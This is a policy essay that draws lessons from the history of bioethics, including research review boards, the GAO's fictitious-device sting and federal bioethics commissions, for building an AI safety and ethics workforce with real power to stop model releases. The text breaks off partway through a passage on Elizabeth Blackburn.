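# What the professionalization of bioethics teaches about building an AI safety and ethics workforce

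## What bioethics is, what makes a profession, and who works on AI safety

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, and also the occupation of advising on them. The Hastings Center, the oldest research institute in the field, dates modern bioethics to the late 1960s. Since then bioethicists have acquired a learned society, a code of ethics, a certificate for those who advise in hospitals, and seats on the committees that review research, treatment and public policy. AI safety is a younger occupation with little of this structure, and several proposals would create it.

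Suppose the proposals to professionalize AI safety succeed, and a safety researcher at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) is certified, has signed a code of ethics and belongs to a professional society. She tests a new model, concludes that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and tells her manager not to release it. Could she stop a launch scheduled for that Thursday?

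The certificate might make her harder to ignore, the code gives her a reason to refuse to sign off, and the society might protest if the company fires her. But whether the launch goes ahead depends on who in the company or government has the power to halt it, and she can have all three without having that power. Bioethicists have faced this problem for fifty years, a few of them with real power and most without, so their history is a good place to look for how ethicists get it.

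### How bioethics became an occupation

The usual account of bioethics begins with scandals, though the dates don't quite fit. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described 22 cases of unethical experiments on patients. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers had deliberately infected residents with hepatitis. In 1972 the public learned of the Tuskegee study, which had left Black men with syphilis untreated, and in 1974 Congress passed a law on research with human subjects. But Stevens (2014) points out in *The History of Bioethics* that Tuskegee became widely known only after the first bioethics institutes had opened.

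Stevens gives more weight to doctors and scientists who asked outsiders for help. Because of new machines, doctors faced choices that their training did not cover. In 1957 an international congress of anesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII when doctors should resuscitate a patient and when they should stop. In the early 1960s Seattle had far more patients with failing kidneys than dialysis machines, and a committee made up mostly of laypeople chose who would get treatment. Some geneticists, with the atomic bomb in mind, thought they had a duty to warn the public about what their field might make possible.

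The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969. To stay independent, they refused university affiliation and, at first, corporate money. The Center's first financing was a loan from Callahan's mother. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, by contrast, opened at Georgetown University two years later. The encyclopedia article *Bioethics Centers* recounts that the institute set up faculty chairs and a degree program with the university's philosophers.

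Refusing corporate money gave the Hastings Center less freedom than its founders had hoped. According to Stevens, foundations and government agencies wanted specific problems solved. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, declined to renew a grant for work on genetic technologies, partly because it saw an "antitechnological" bias and partly because the Center had not given screening agencies any guidelines. Over time the Center settled into writing guidelines for technologies that everyone presumed would go ahead. It published advice on carrying out mass genetic screening, but would not join a lawsuit that Black groups brought against compulsory sickle-cell tests for schoolchildren.

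By the 1990s American bioethicists had three national societies. Kopelman describes their merger in *1997*, a collection of founders' memories. The oldest society, dating from 1969, began with physicians, hospital clergy and theologians. Another grew out of a 1985 conference for people who advised on cases in hospitals, and the newest, from 1994, leaned toward academic research and policy. Around the time of the merger they had 842, 149 and 613 members respectively. Members voted on the merger by mail in the fall of 1997, and the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) began in January 1998. By that November it had about 1,200 members, fewer than the three societies' combined 1,604, presumably in part because many people had belonged to more than one.

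The new society had to decide whether to take positions on moral questions. Erich Loewy, whose family had fled the Nazis in Vienna, argued that a profession by definition professes some values. Tristram Engelhardt, a libertarian, replied that a professional organization has to accommodate members who reasonably disagree. One founding board member recalls that both threatened to quit if they lost. Loewy did quit, while Engelhardt remained a member for the rest of his life.

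Even with a society, nobody controlled who could call themselves a bioethicist. In *Bioethics Today and Its History*, Grossman asked Arthur Derse, then ASBH's president, who gets to give opinions on bioethical matters, and Derse answered, "Anyone who wants to." Callahan told Grossman that bioethics was an unregulated profession in an uncredentialed field. He saw this as an advantage because it kept the field from becoming too rigid.

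### What makes an occupation a profession

Callahan's phrase sounds like a contradiction, and on some definitions it is one. Sociologists have argued for decades about what separates a profession from other occupations. In the 1950s and 1960s, they mostly listed the traits of a profession. Saks reviews these lists in *Defining a Profession* and finds that most included advanced knowledge, educational credentials, a code of ethics and some form of altruism. Critics complained that the lists repeated what professionals liked to believe about themselves.

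Saks prefers a legal definition, in which an occupation becomes a profession when the state helps it exclude outsiders from the market, usually through a register of practitioners. His examples suggest that expertise alone is not enough. British doctors won their legal standing in 1858, when hospitals were still more likely to kill patients than cure them. In the United States, pharmacists and optometrists had similar amounts of training but different legal powers to diagnose and prescribe. The British government chose herbalists for statutory regulation but not acupuncturists, who knew as much and were arguably better organized.

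Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, gives knowledge a bigger role. In his account, occupations compete for "jurisdiction", which *A Disputed Hegemony*, a history of Dutch neurosurgery, defines as the link between a profession and its work. A group wins jurisdiction over a task by convincing outsiders that it does the task better than its rivals. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of Abbott's book of the same name, gives the example of psychotherapists, who took over troubled people from the clergy this way, and of lawyers and accountants, who instead negotiated a division of labor. Groups use abstract knowledge to compete for jurisdiction. Any occupation can get a license or write a code of ethics, Abbott observes in a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), citing beauticians and real estate agents. Only a group with abstract knowledge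 can redefine a new problem as its own, as medicine did with alcoholism and with hyperactive children.

Bioethics does rather well on Abbott's test because its practitioners took a short list of principles written for experiments on human subjects (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and, with some additions, applied it in hospitals and well beyond. Stevens calls these principles the field's managerial toolbox. Bioethics does badly on Saks's test because no law reserves ethical advice for bioethicists. A hospital or drug company that dislikes one bioethicist's opinion can ask another, or do without advice.

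AI safety is in a similar position, and its jurisdiction is less settled. Safety researchers, security engineers, lawyers, product managers and government officials can each plausibly claim that it is their job to judge whether a model is safe to release. A shared body of theory might help safety researchers establish their claim, but a statute that named them would help more.

People also usually expect a profession to regulate itself. In *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick define professionalism as an arrangement in which members of an occupation, rather than their employers or customers, largely control how they do and judge their work. They distinguish workplaces that professionals own or control, such as law firms, from those where professionals work within a larger organization that others run, such as hospitals, schools and the finance departments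 of big corporations. Most hospital ethicists and every safety team at a frontier lab work in the second kind of workplace, where the employer directs their work even if their standards come from colleagues elsewhere.

### Certificates, licenses, advice and vetoes

Certification is a private body's statement that a person has met its standard. It is voluntary, and people without the certificate may still do the work. ASBH's certificate for hospital ethics consultants, the HEC-C, is an example. Wyzynski (2024), in *Professionalization of Clinical Bioethics*, argues for extending such standards from hospital work to research ethics and organizational ethics. Licensing is a legal rule that only approved people or organizations may do a given kind of work. *Medical Personnel*, an encyclopedia article on the sociology of medicine, traces much of doctors' strength to the legal monopoly that licensing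 gives them.

A license determines who may do a job, but not whether anyone has to listen to them. For example, a law might require a licensed safety engineer to sign off on every new AI model. This would help somewhat, because the company could no longer ask an intern to sign, and an engineer who might lose her license would think harder before signing. But if she refused, the company could look for a more lenient licensed engineer, unless the law also made the first refusal binding.

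Advisory authority is the right to be heard before someone else makes a decision. A veto is the power to stop an activity, and others in the organization cannot override its use. In US research, the institutional review board has this kind of veto. It is a committee that must approve covered studies on human subjects before they start.

Advice can have limited influence because the person receiving it often decides when to ask for it. In 1969 the parents of a newborn with Down syndrome at Johns Hopkins Hospital refused an operation for a blocked intestine, and the baby starved to death over 15 days. After a film about the case caused public outrage, Stevens reports, the hospital's directors announced an interdisciplinary board to advise on difficult cases. Parents had no right to insist on such help. At that time the physician still decided whether to call for it, and a physician who saw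 no difficulty in a case had no reason to do so.

Advisers and people with vetoes can both be captured, meaning that pay, career prospects, access or a shared outlook leads them to serve those they oversee. Capture can involve a bribe, but more often the overseer hopes for a job in the industry, needs its cooperation to see anything at all, or has spent so long among its people that their assumptions feel like common sense. Funding can also shape a field without changing anyone's opinion. *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* argues more generally that how people organize and fund bioethical work affects what counts as bioethics.

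The Hastings Center is a borderline case of capture. No company had bought it, but grant money shifted its work away from whether to use a technology and toward how to use it. "Capture" is probably too strong a word, since the Center also avoided advocacy to keep fellows with different politics working together. Outsiders can more easily find out who pays an overseer than what the overseer privately thinks, so it is hard to tell whether an overseer who approves everything is captive or has seen nothing worth refusing.

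### Who works on AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety practitioners are paid to find, measure or reduce serious harm from AI systems. At AI labs, they test models for dangerous abilities, study how the models work internally, train them to refuse certain requests and watch for misuse after release. Others work at universities, nonprofits and government institutes, where many deal with policy and law rather than code.

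AI ethics practitioners work on fairness, privacy, accountability and similar issues in AI products, usually inside a company. They might check whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men, or whether the company had permission to use the photographs it trained a model on. They tend to come from law, philosophy, social science or computing, and their job titles often mention "responsible AI", "trust" or "policy", which makes them hard to count.

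Many problems, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, concern both groups, and the people involved don't divide neatly into two camps. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. An AI safety society would therefore face the quarrel between Loewy and Engelhardt early on, because some members would want it to call for a halt to frontier development while others would be working on the next model.

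*AI safety fieldbuilding*, from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Such totals usually come from listing the organizations known for this work and estimating the staff at each. This method misses university researchers who do the same work under another name, and it can include people at broad institutes who spend most of their time on something else. By this rough count, AI safety in 2025 was about as large as ASBH was at its founding.

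A more recent count, from March 2026, covers only the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) concluded from what she called a rough estimate that the labs' safety-focused staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the count at roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, and two or three at xAI. Mentat adds that the count does not define safety work. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, and counting a few hundred such engineers as safety staff would double the percentage.

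There is no single route into AI safety work. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists fellowships, residencies and courses that take applicants from outside the universities and labs, cover their costs and have them do real research. Most explicitly accept applicants without a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. What a newcomer learns depends heavily on the mentor. Garg's December 2026 survey of four programs, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, treats each project on offer as a bet by senior researchers on what matters. The projects share no common syllabus or examination, so a body that wanted to certify AI safety practitioners would first have to decide what all of them ought to know.

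### The questions to put to each case

Titles are a poor guide to authority, because a "chief ethics officer" may have none and a committee with an unremarkable name may be able to shut down a laboratory. Four questions are a better guide, and they apply equally to a hospital committee in Texas and a safety team in San Francisco.

- Who appoints these people, who pays them, and who can dismiss them?
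- What can they see, and does anyone else choose what to show them?
- What can they stop, and who can overrule them?
- Whom can they tell outside the organization, and what happens to them if they do?

The answers depend on one another. A veto is worth little to a committee that sees only uncontroversial cases. Full access helps little if the executive whose project is under review can fire the reviewer at will. The right to raise concerns outside the organization can partly make up for the lack of a veto, provided that someone outside has the power to act. The researcher with the Thursday launch might have no say over the release but still be able to delay it, if she could lawfully take her test results to a regulator with the power to make the company wait. If her contract forbids that, or no such regulator exists, she can only try to persuade her manager before the launch, or resign if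 that fails.

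## Research review boards and their power to stop a study

In 1966 Peter Buxtun, who interviewed patients with venereal disease for the US Public Health Service in San Francisco, wrote to his superiors to object to a study the agency was running around Tuskegee, Alabama. The study was tracking the course of syphilis in Black men without treating them. In 1969 the agency asked a panel made up almost entirely of doctors whether to continue the study, and the panel voted to continue. In 1972 Buxtun took the story to the Associated Press, and the government ended the study that year.

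The Public Health Service had begun the study forty years earlier, in 1932, to record the natural course of syphilis. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, notes in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the researchers did not offer it to the men until the Associated Press article appeared.

Henry Beecher, a physician who exposed unethical experiments in 1966, wrote for other physicians and thought a conscientious investigator was a patient's best protection. Congress wanted more protection, and the National Research Act of 1974 required any organization that applied for federal health funding for research on people to set up an institutional review board (IRB). Celie and Prager's introduction to the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2016) traces the Act partly to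 Beecher's revelations. The Act also created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, the source of the three principles that bioethicists later brought into hospitals.

### How the federal rule works

Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46) governs these boards. People in the field call its core the Common Rule because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 19 other federal departments and agencies follow some version of it. To see how HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) works, suppose a university psychologist wins a federal grant to test whether a chatbot helps people with depression.

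The researcher's study needs review because a federal agency is funding it and she will interact with living people to produce generalizable knowledge. Some research is exempt, such as taste tests of wholesome food, and journalism and intelligence work are not research under the rule. Her university must promise the government in writing that it will comply with the rule. She may not begin until the university certifies that a board has approved the study.

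The board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds. One must work mainly in science and another mainly outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the university, even through a close relative. Members get their power from their seats on the board. They need relevant experience between them, but none has to be a bioethicist or hold a credential in ethics. A psychologist, a nurse, a statistician, a lawyer and a retired minister could lawfully review the chatbot study.

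A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions but may not otherwise take part in the review. If the psychologist sat on the board, she could explain her chatbot but not vote on it.

The members then check that the researcher has kept the risks as low as she can and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits. They also look at how she will choose participants, what she will tell them before they agree, and how she will protect their data. One experienced member can sometimes approve a minimal-risk study alone, but only the full board can refuse one, and it must meet to do so. The board must then give the researcher its reasons in writing and let her respond.

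Under the regulation, boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, including its effects on public policy. So the board can ask whether the chatbot might make a participant suicidal, but not whether a company might use the results to keep lonely people talking to its product. This limit is sensible for most medical research, since a committee of five is not especially good at predicting long-range effects. But it matters a great deal for AI, because many of the worst risks fall on people who never took part in the research.

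After approval, the board reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can send someone to watch researchers obtain consent. It can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), included this power in June 2026. The board must also have a procedure for promptly reporting suspensions, serious violations and unexpected dangers to the federal government, a requirement Buxtun's superiors never faced.

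Under the most important clause, university officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB." The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same clause in its rules for drug and device trials, under *Review by institution* in the eCFR. A university president who badly wants the grant, and who may be able to fire everyone on the board from their day jobs, still cannot lawfully start the study over the board's refusal.

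The head of a federal agency can waive parts of the Common Rule, including board review, for particular research if the alternative procedures respect the Belmont principles. The people who want the study cannot grant the waiver themselves, and the agency must normally publish a notice justifying it.

If AI companies worked under a clause like this, neither the safety researcher's manager nor the chief executive could have released the model that Thursday. Whether the researcher could rely on the clause in practice would depend on who had appointed the board.

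### Boards that depend on the people they review

Universities and hospitals choose the members of their own boards. According to GAO, these boards consist largely of unpaid volunteers, such as professors and physicians, who fit the work around their other duties. They review their colleagues' studies, and their employer earns money from the ones they approve. The conflict-of-interest rule covers a member's own interests but not the institution's. Some universities keep the officials who raise research funding off their boards, but federal regulations do not require it.

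Even the rule on members' own conflicts of interest is hard to enforce. For a study published in 2015, Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed board members at academic institutions. GAO reports that 25% of members with conflicts had voted on a protocol in which they had one, and 20% did not always disclose their conflicts to the board, down from 45% ten years earlier.

The larger change was the growth of boards that belong to no university or hospital. GAO calls them independent boards, and the large ones are companies that charge for reviews. The first opened in 1968. In 1981 the FDA extended its review requirement to trials outside institutions, such as those in doctors' private offices, where there was often no board to review them. Drug companies then began paying for far more research, and around 1989 their spending on clinical trials exceeded the entire budget of the National Institutes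 of Health.

Federal agencies later helped the commercial boards grow further. In a trial with forty hospitals, forty boards might each review the same protocol and ask for different changes. The FDA recommended a single board for such trials in 2006, and the Common Rule has required one for most federally supported studies at more than one institution since 2020. Companies with full-time staff were well placed to take on this work.

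Independent boards reviewed 25% of the research on experimental drugs in the FDA's data in 2012 and 48% in 2021, when university boards reviewed 42%. The pandemic probably exaggerated the end of this rise, because many universities and hospitals had suspended other research. Meanwhile, private equity firms were buying and merging boards. By 2021 two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share, or about 44% of all the drug research in the data, slightly more than all university boards combined.

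A company that hires its own reviewer can also get around the veto. A hospital's president cannot overrule the hospital's board, but a drug company that dislikes one commercial board's decisions can send its next study to another, a practice critics call "IRB shopping". In 2002 the FDA considered requiring sponsors to tell each board about earlier reviews of the same study, but it dropped the idea in 2006.

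### The fictitious device

A House committee began investigating review boards in 2007 after learning that one of them, Copernicus, had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud. Representative Bart Stupak said the committee wanted to know whether boards were rubber-stamping studies and whether researchers were choosing the quickest and cheapest boards, BioWorld reported. The committee asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate undercover.

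Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress how GAO investigators invented a medical device company, with a mailbox for an address, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators wrote a deliberately vague protocol from material on the internet, forged a medical license for the lead researcher and falsely stated that the FDA had cleared the device. They sent the package to three real independent boards, which they picked because those boards asked for less paperwork than others.

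One board approved the protocol unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe", and the board mainly asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade education could read. It never checked the FDA's public database for the supposed clearance or asked to see the animal tests that the protocol mentioned. The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and an employee of the other called it junk. None of the three boards questioned the forged license.

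The investigators also set up a fake review board, advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" and registered it with HHS through an online form. A real company that hoped to add one of its clinics to an ongoing trial sent the board a protocol for invasive surgery, and five other companies made inquiries. The fake device company named the board as its reviewer in a written promise to HHS to follow the rules, and HHS approved the promise. The office responsible had three employees to handle about 300 board registrations and 300 such promises a month, and its officials said they did not check whether the information was true.

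Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, the board that approved the device, agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and was closing by the end of April 2009 (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*).

GAO tested only three boards and had looked for lenient ones, so its results can't show how common such approvals were. Two of the three did their job, but the fake company needed only one approval, and they had no way to stop the third board from giving it. When applicants choose their own board, a determined applicant can look for the most lenient one, however strict the others are.

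### The case for commercial boards

Commercial boards are easier to defend than Coast's story suggests, because they appear to work faster. Independent boards told GAO that they typically took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while university and hospital boards reported about 18 weeks. Those figures come from only two boards of each kind, but Sandra Berry and colleagues at the RAND Corporation found in 2019 that full review at university boards averaged 44 days. A delay of several months can matter to a patient waiting for a trial to open.

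Commercial boards can review studies quickly without being careless, because they often meet at least once a week, pay their members and employ trained staff. A volunteer board that meets less often can take months without examining the study any more carefully. University boards sometimes also spend time improving a study's design, although their job is to decide whether it would harm anyone.

Consistency is another advantage of using one board for a whole trial. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that critics have long complained about how differently boards judge research. If forty hospitals send a protocol to forty boards, participants in the same trial may sign different consent forms for no good reason. A large commercial board also sees many similar trials, so it may recognize a danger that would be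 new to a small hospital's board.

Defenders of commercial boards can fairly add that university boards have a financial conflict too, since a university that expects a large grant has as much reason to want approval as a company that hopes for repeat business. Some commercial boards forbid members to own shares in the company and keep sales staff out of meetings. Several experts nonetheless told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study, and to do it quickly, to please a client. Keeping sales staff out of meetings does not remove that pressure, because members know the company needs clients in order to pay them.

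FDA inspections give this worry a little support. Between 2010 and 2021, 7% of inspections of independent boards led to official action, the most serious result, compared with 4% of inspections overall. This is weak evidence because the difference is small and the FDA does not choose which boards to inspect at random.

### Who checks the boards

Federal inspectors visit few research review boards. GAO counted about 2,300 active boards in the United States. The FDA made an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. The HHS Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees federally funded research, averaged seven, or fewer than 1% of the boards it is responsible for. The office had about 21 staff, three or four of whom worked on compliance. It did not complete a routine inspection of an independent board until 2022, when it found violations.

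The two agencies also look for different things. An FDA inspector examines up to three research protocols. The HHS office sends a team of eight to ten, reads the files on 30 to 50 studies and sits in on a board meeting. About half of the HHS office's routine inspections found that the board had broken a rule. The agencies classify violations differently, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the FDA's low rate of serious findings is less reassuring because its inspectors examine so few protocols.

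Neither agency had good information for choosing which boards to inspect. The agencies use the number of studies each board reports reviewing, but the HHS office did not check these numbers. One organization with eight boards had entered its total number of studies for each board, so each looked about eight times as busy as it was.

The FDA has since found that independent boards review about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each of them at least once every five years, according to GAO's update on its recommendations. In December 2025 the HHS office was still working on a way to choose boards by risk and said staff cuts had slowed the work.

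### Do review boards protect anyone?

Nobody has measured how well review boards protect people in research. GAO found that neither agency had assessed this, although the HHS inspector general had recommended work on such measures in 1998. Protection is hard to measure. A participant may stay safe because of the board, the researcher or luck, and a harmful study that a researcher never proposed does not appear in the data.

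Failures are easier to find. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhea and kidney failure. Kutz told Congress that the drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure participants were told about them. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 sites gave premature babies either higher or lower levels of oxygen, all within accepted guidelines, to see which better protected their eyesight. More babies died in the lower-oxygen group. The HHS office later found that the board at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had approved consent forms that did not mention the risk of death. The trial's findings led pediatricians to change their guidelines and probably saved other babies, but the parents should still have known what they were agreeing to.

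The case for boards rests mostly on common sense. It is hard to imagine a researcher today proposing to withhold penicillin from men with syphilis, or a board approving the plan. Surveys that Prunkl and colleagues cite suggest that people generally regard the boards as useful and necessary, though critics complain about bureaucracy and inconsistent decisions. None of this is proof, but requiring researchers to explain a study beforehand to strangers who can refuse it probably prevents some of the worst studies.

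There is even less evidence that credentials improve review boards. Board members need no credentials, but Berry and colleagues found that 52% of the administrators who run the boards held a professional certificate. FDA officials told GAO that there was no evidence that certifying staff improved a board's reviews, and neither they nor HHS officials knew of any evidence that accrediting whole organizations did. On a site visit, an accreditor reviews policies and interviews staff but does not examine the board's meetings or decisions.

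Experts have suggested better tests, such as sending boards mock protocols with hidden ethical problems. GAO ran roughly this kind of test with its fictitious device, and the test distinguished one careless board from two careful ones. HHS has since held public meetings on how to measure effectiveness, but GAO reports that HHS did not adopt any new measure.

### Research that no board has to see

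The real company that sent its surgery protocol to GAO's fictitious board had broken no federal rule, because it was paying for the research itself and the study did not involve a product that the FDA regulates. The federal government does not require review of such studies. States may require more. Maryland, for example, applies the federal rule to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it.

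Facebook's mood experiment is the best-known example of this gap. For a week in January 2012, the company changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. Some saw fewer cheerful posts from their friends, and others saw fewer gloomy ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. People who saw fewer cheerful posts went on to write gloomier ones. The effect was tiny, but Facebook had not told users that it was trying to alter their moods.

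Under the Common Rule, an experiment that manipulates people's surroundings for research purposes counts as human subjects research. If Cornell had run this experiment with a federal grant, it would have needed a review board's approval. But Facebook paid for the experiment and collected the data. Cornell's board decided that no review was needed because the university's researchers had worked only with the results. Facebook said that users had agreed to such research when they accepted its data policy.

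After a public outcry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study, added an editorial expression of concern. The journal's editor acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. Later in 2014, Facebook announced its own internal review process, which it was free to design, change or abolish.

Like Facebook's study, an AI company's self-funded test of how well a chatbot changes its customers' political opinions would fall outside the Common Rule. Even if Congress extended the rule to all private research, review boards would still have to ignore a study's long-range effects. In a study of whether a model helps amateurs plan a biological attack, the board would review the amateurs' privacy and safety during the test but would have no authority to consider whether the company should release the model.

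Many boards would also struggle to understand the research. Yuan, Vanea and colleagues (2020), in *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers*, note that review boards often lack the technical expertise to judge AI projects, and that industry-funded ethics committees may have conflicts of interest. They would rather train researchers to notice ethical problems. That is close to Beecher's view of the conscientious investigator and has the same weakness, because it gives nobody the power to stop investigators who are not conscientious.

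### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

At Stanford University, a group that included the computer scientist Michael Bernstein, the political scientist Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus designed the Ethics and Society Review to ask some of the questions that an IRB may not ask, about harm to society rather than to the people in a study. To make busy researchers take part, they tied the review to the university's own grant money.

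Researchers who applied to a large AI grant program at Stanford had to add a short statement to their proposals. In it, they described the risks their work might pose to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and committed to ways of reducing those risks. A panel of professors from several disciplines commented on the statements. If the panel saw a problem that the researchers had missed or dismissed, it worked with them until they had a better plan. The program released the money only after the researchers completed the review.

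The Stanford panel's review is stronger than review at publication because the panel saw projects while their designers could still change them. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors to describe the broader impacts of their papers. Prunkl and colleagues report that the organizers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers and rejected four. By then the authors had finished the research, and a rejected author could still post the paper online.

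Bernstein, Levi and colleagues evaluated the panel's first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). The most common concerns the panel raised were harm to minority groups, planning that excluded the people affected, "dual use" (the risk that others might use the work to cause harm), and datasets that left some groups out. All 26 researchers who answered the survey were willing to go through the review again, and 15 (58%) felt it had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

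These numbers are encouraging for a process that academics might have resented. But they measure what researchers thought of the review, not whether their projects did less harm. Researchers may also like a panel of colleagues partly because it mostly asks for improvements and rarely blocks their work.

The Stanford panel has leverage only over people who need the grant. A professor with other funding can skip the review, and a frontier lab does not need the panel's approval to train a model. The lab's investors and board of directors could demand a similar review before releasing funds for the next training run, but that would delay the product they hope will earn their money back.

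## Government bioethics commissions and the genome project's ethics budget

The law that made research review boards compulsory in 1974 also set up a temporary commission to work out what the boards should look for. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research had eleven members and lasted until 1978. Federal officials turned its reports into rules that researchers still follow, although the commission itself could not stop a study or write a regulation. Later commissions also had distinguished members, but presidents found it much easier to ignore them, replace their members or close them.

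### The commission that the health secretary had to answer

Under the U.S. *National Research Act* (1974), the secretary of health, education and welfare chose the commission's members. His department included the Public Health Service, which had run the Tuskegee study, but Congress limited his control over the commission. Exactly five of the eleven members had to have done research on human subjects, so the other six could outvote them. Members elected their own chair, hired their own staff and served until the commission finished its work. Federal agencies had to give the commission the information it needed.

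Once the commission made a recommendation about research, the secretary had 60 days to publish it and invite comments, and 180 more to decide whether to adopt it. He then had to either act on it as quickly as was feasible or publish his reasons for refusing. He could not legally ignore an unwelcome recommendation, as officials often do, and his reasons for refusing would have had to satisfy a Congress still angry about Tuskegee.

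Congress went further on fetal research. The department could not fund research on living fetuses, except to help a fetus survive, until the commission had made its recommendations. Scientists who wanted this research to resume therefore needed the commission to finish its work. The secretary could still reject the commission's advice, but he had to wait for it before funding could resume.

The commission's best-known work is the Belmont Report, published in 1979. It set out three principles and tied each to something a review board could check. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice requires choosing subjects fairly. Early drafts had seven principles. *Anything new under the sun?* (Casiraghi, 2023), a history of official ethics bodies, recounts that one commissioner found the list too long and not "crisp enough". *What's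 the Use?* (Brian and Cook‐Deegan, 2017) describes the final version as the touchstone of the federal rules.

Researchers had little reason to fight these principles. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, two bioethicists whom Casiraghi quotes, called them "post hoc philosophical backfilling" for practices that scientists had supposedly accepted for years. The commission also left oversight with review boards, where researchers usually hold most of the seats. So its success doesn't show that it could have imposed rules that researchers strongly opposed.

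The same commission also produced a now largely forgotten report, a special study Congress had requested on what advances in biology might mean for society. The commission handed most of the work to a contractor. Brian and Cook-Deegan describe the result as 568 pages long and barely coherent. A better report might have had more influence, but the secretary's duty to respond did not cover this study, so no official had to answer it.

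### What happened to the later commissions

In 1978 Congress created a second commission, the President's Commission, and gave it wider reach. It worked from 1980 to 1983 and could send recommendations to any federal agency, which had to publish them and give a reasoned answer on the same timetable. Its report on the definition of death became the model for state laws. Its 1981 proposal that all agencies adopt one set of research rules led to the Common Rule, although the agencies took ten years to agree on it.

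The duty to respond did not always produce action. The same commission reported on how to compensate people injured in research, and federal research offices had still not acted 35 years later. Capron (2017), who had been the commission's executive director, explains in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* that only Congress could enforce the duty, and only if it cared that an agency was late. Once the commission closed, nobody was left to press for action.

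Officials could also block research by leaving an ethics body empty. Federal rules in the 1970s barred the health department from funding any in vitro fertilization research that its Ethics Advisory Board had not reviewed. The department let the board lapse around 1980 and did not appoint another. With no board to review projects, the government funded no such research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Britain's Warnock Committee, by contrast, proposed a permanent licensing body for this work in 1984.

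Commissions created by Congress could also fail. Congress set up a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee and chose its members itself. The committee lasted from 1988 to 1990 and published nothing, because the members of Congress who oversaw it deadlocked over abortion. *Free the National Bioethics Commission*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that political operatives tend to judge appointments to these bodies solely by their effect on the abortion dispute.

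From the mid-1990s, presidents created the commissions by executive order. Their role in choosing members changed little, since the president or a deputy had also picked the members of the two successful commissions, as *A Broader Bioethics* points out. But a president could now replace a predecessor's commission without needing Congress to abolish it. Bill Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission closed in 2001, and George W. Bush set up the President's Council on Bioethics that November. Barack Obama replaced Bush's council with a commission of his own.

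Presidents could also use advice without following it. In 1994 an expert panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended that the government allow researchers to create some embryos purely for study. Clinton rejected the idea within hours. According to Brian and Cook‐Deegan, this let him look moderate next to the panel while adopting many of its less controversial proposals.

### The removal of Elizabeth Blackburn

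Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist who had helped discover an enzyme linked to cancer growth, joined Bush's council knowing that he opposed some of the embryo research she supported. She and Janet Rowley, a geneticist on the council, write in *Reason as Our Guide* (Blackburn and Rowley, 2004) that they accepted their seats only after Bush and the chairman, Leon Kass, assured them that the council's statements would reflect their views.

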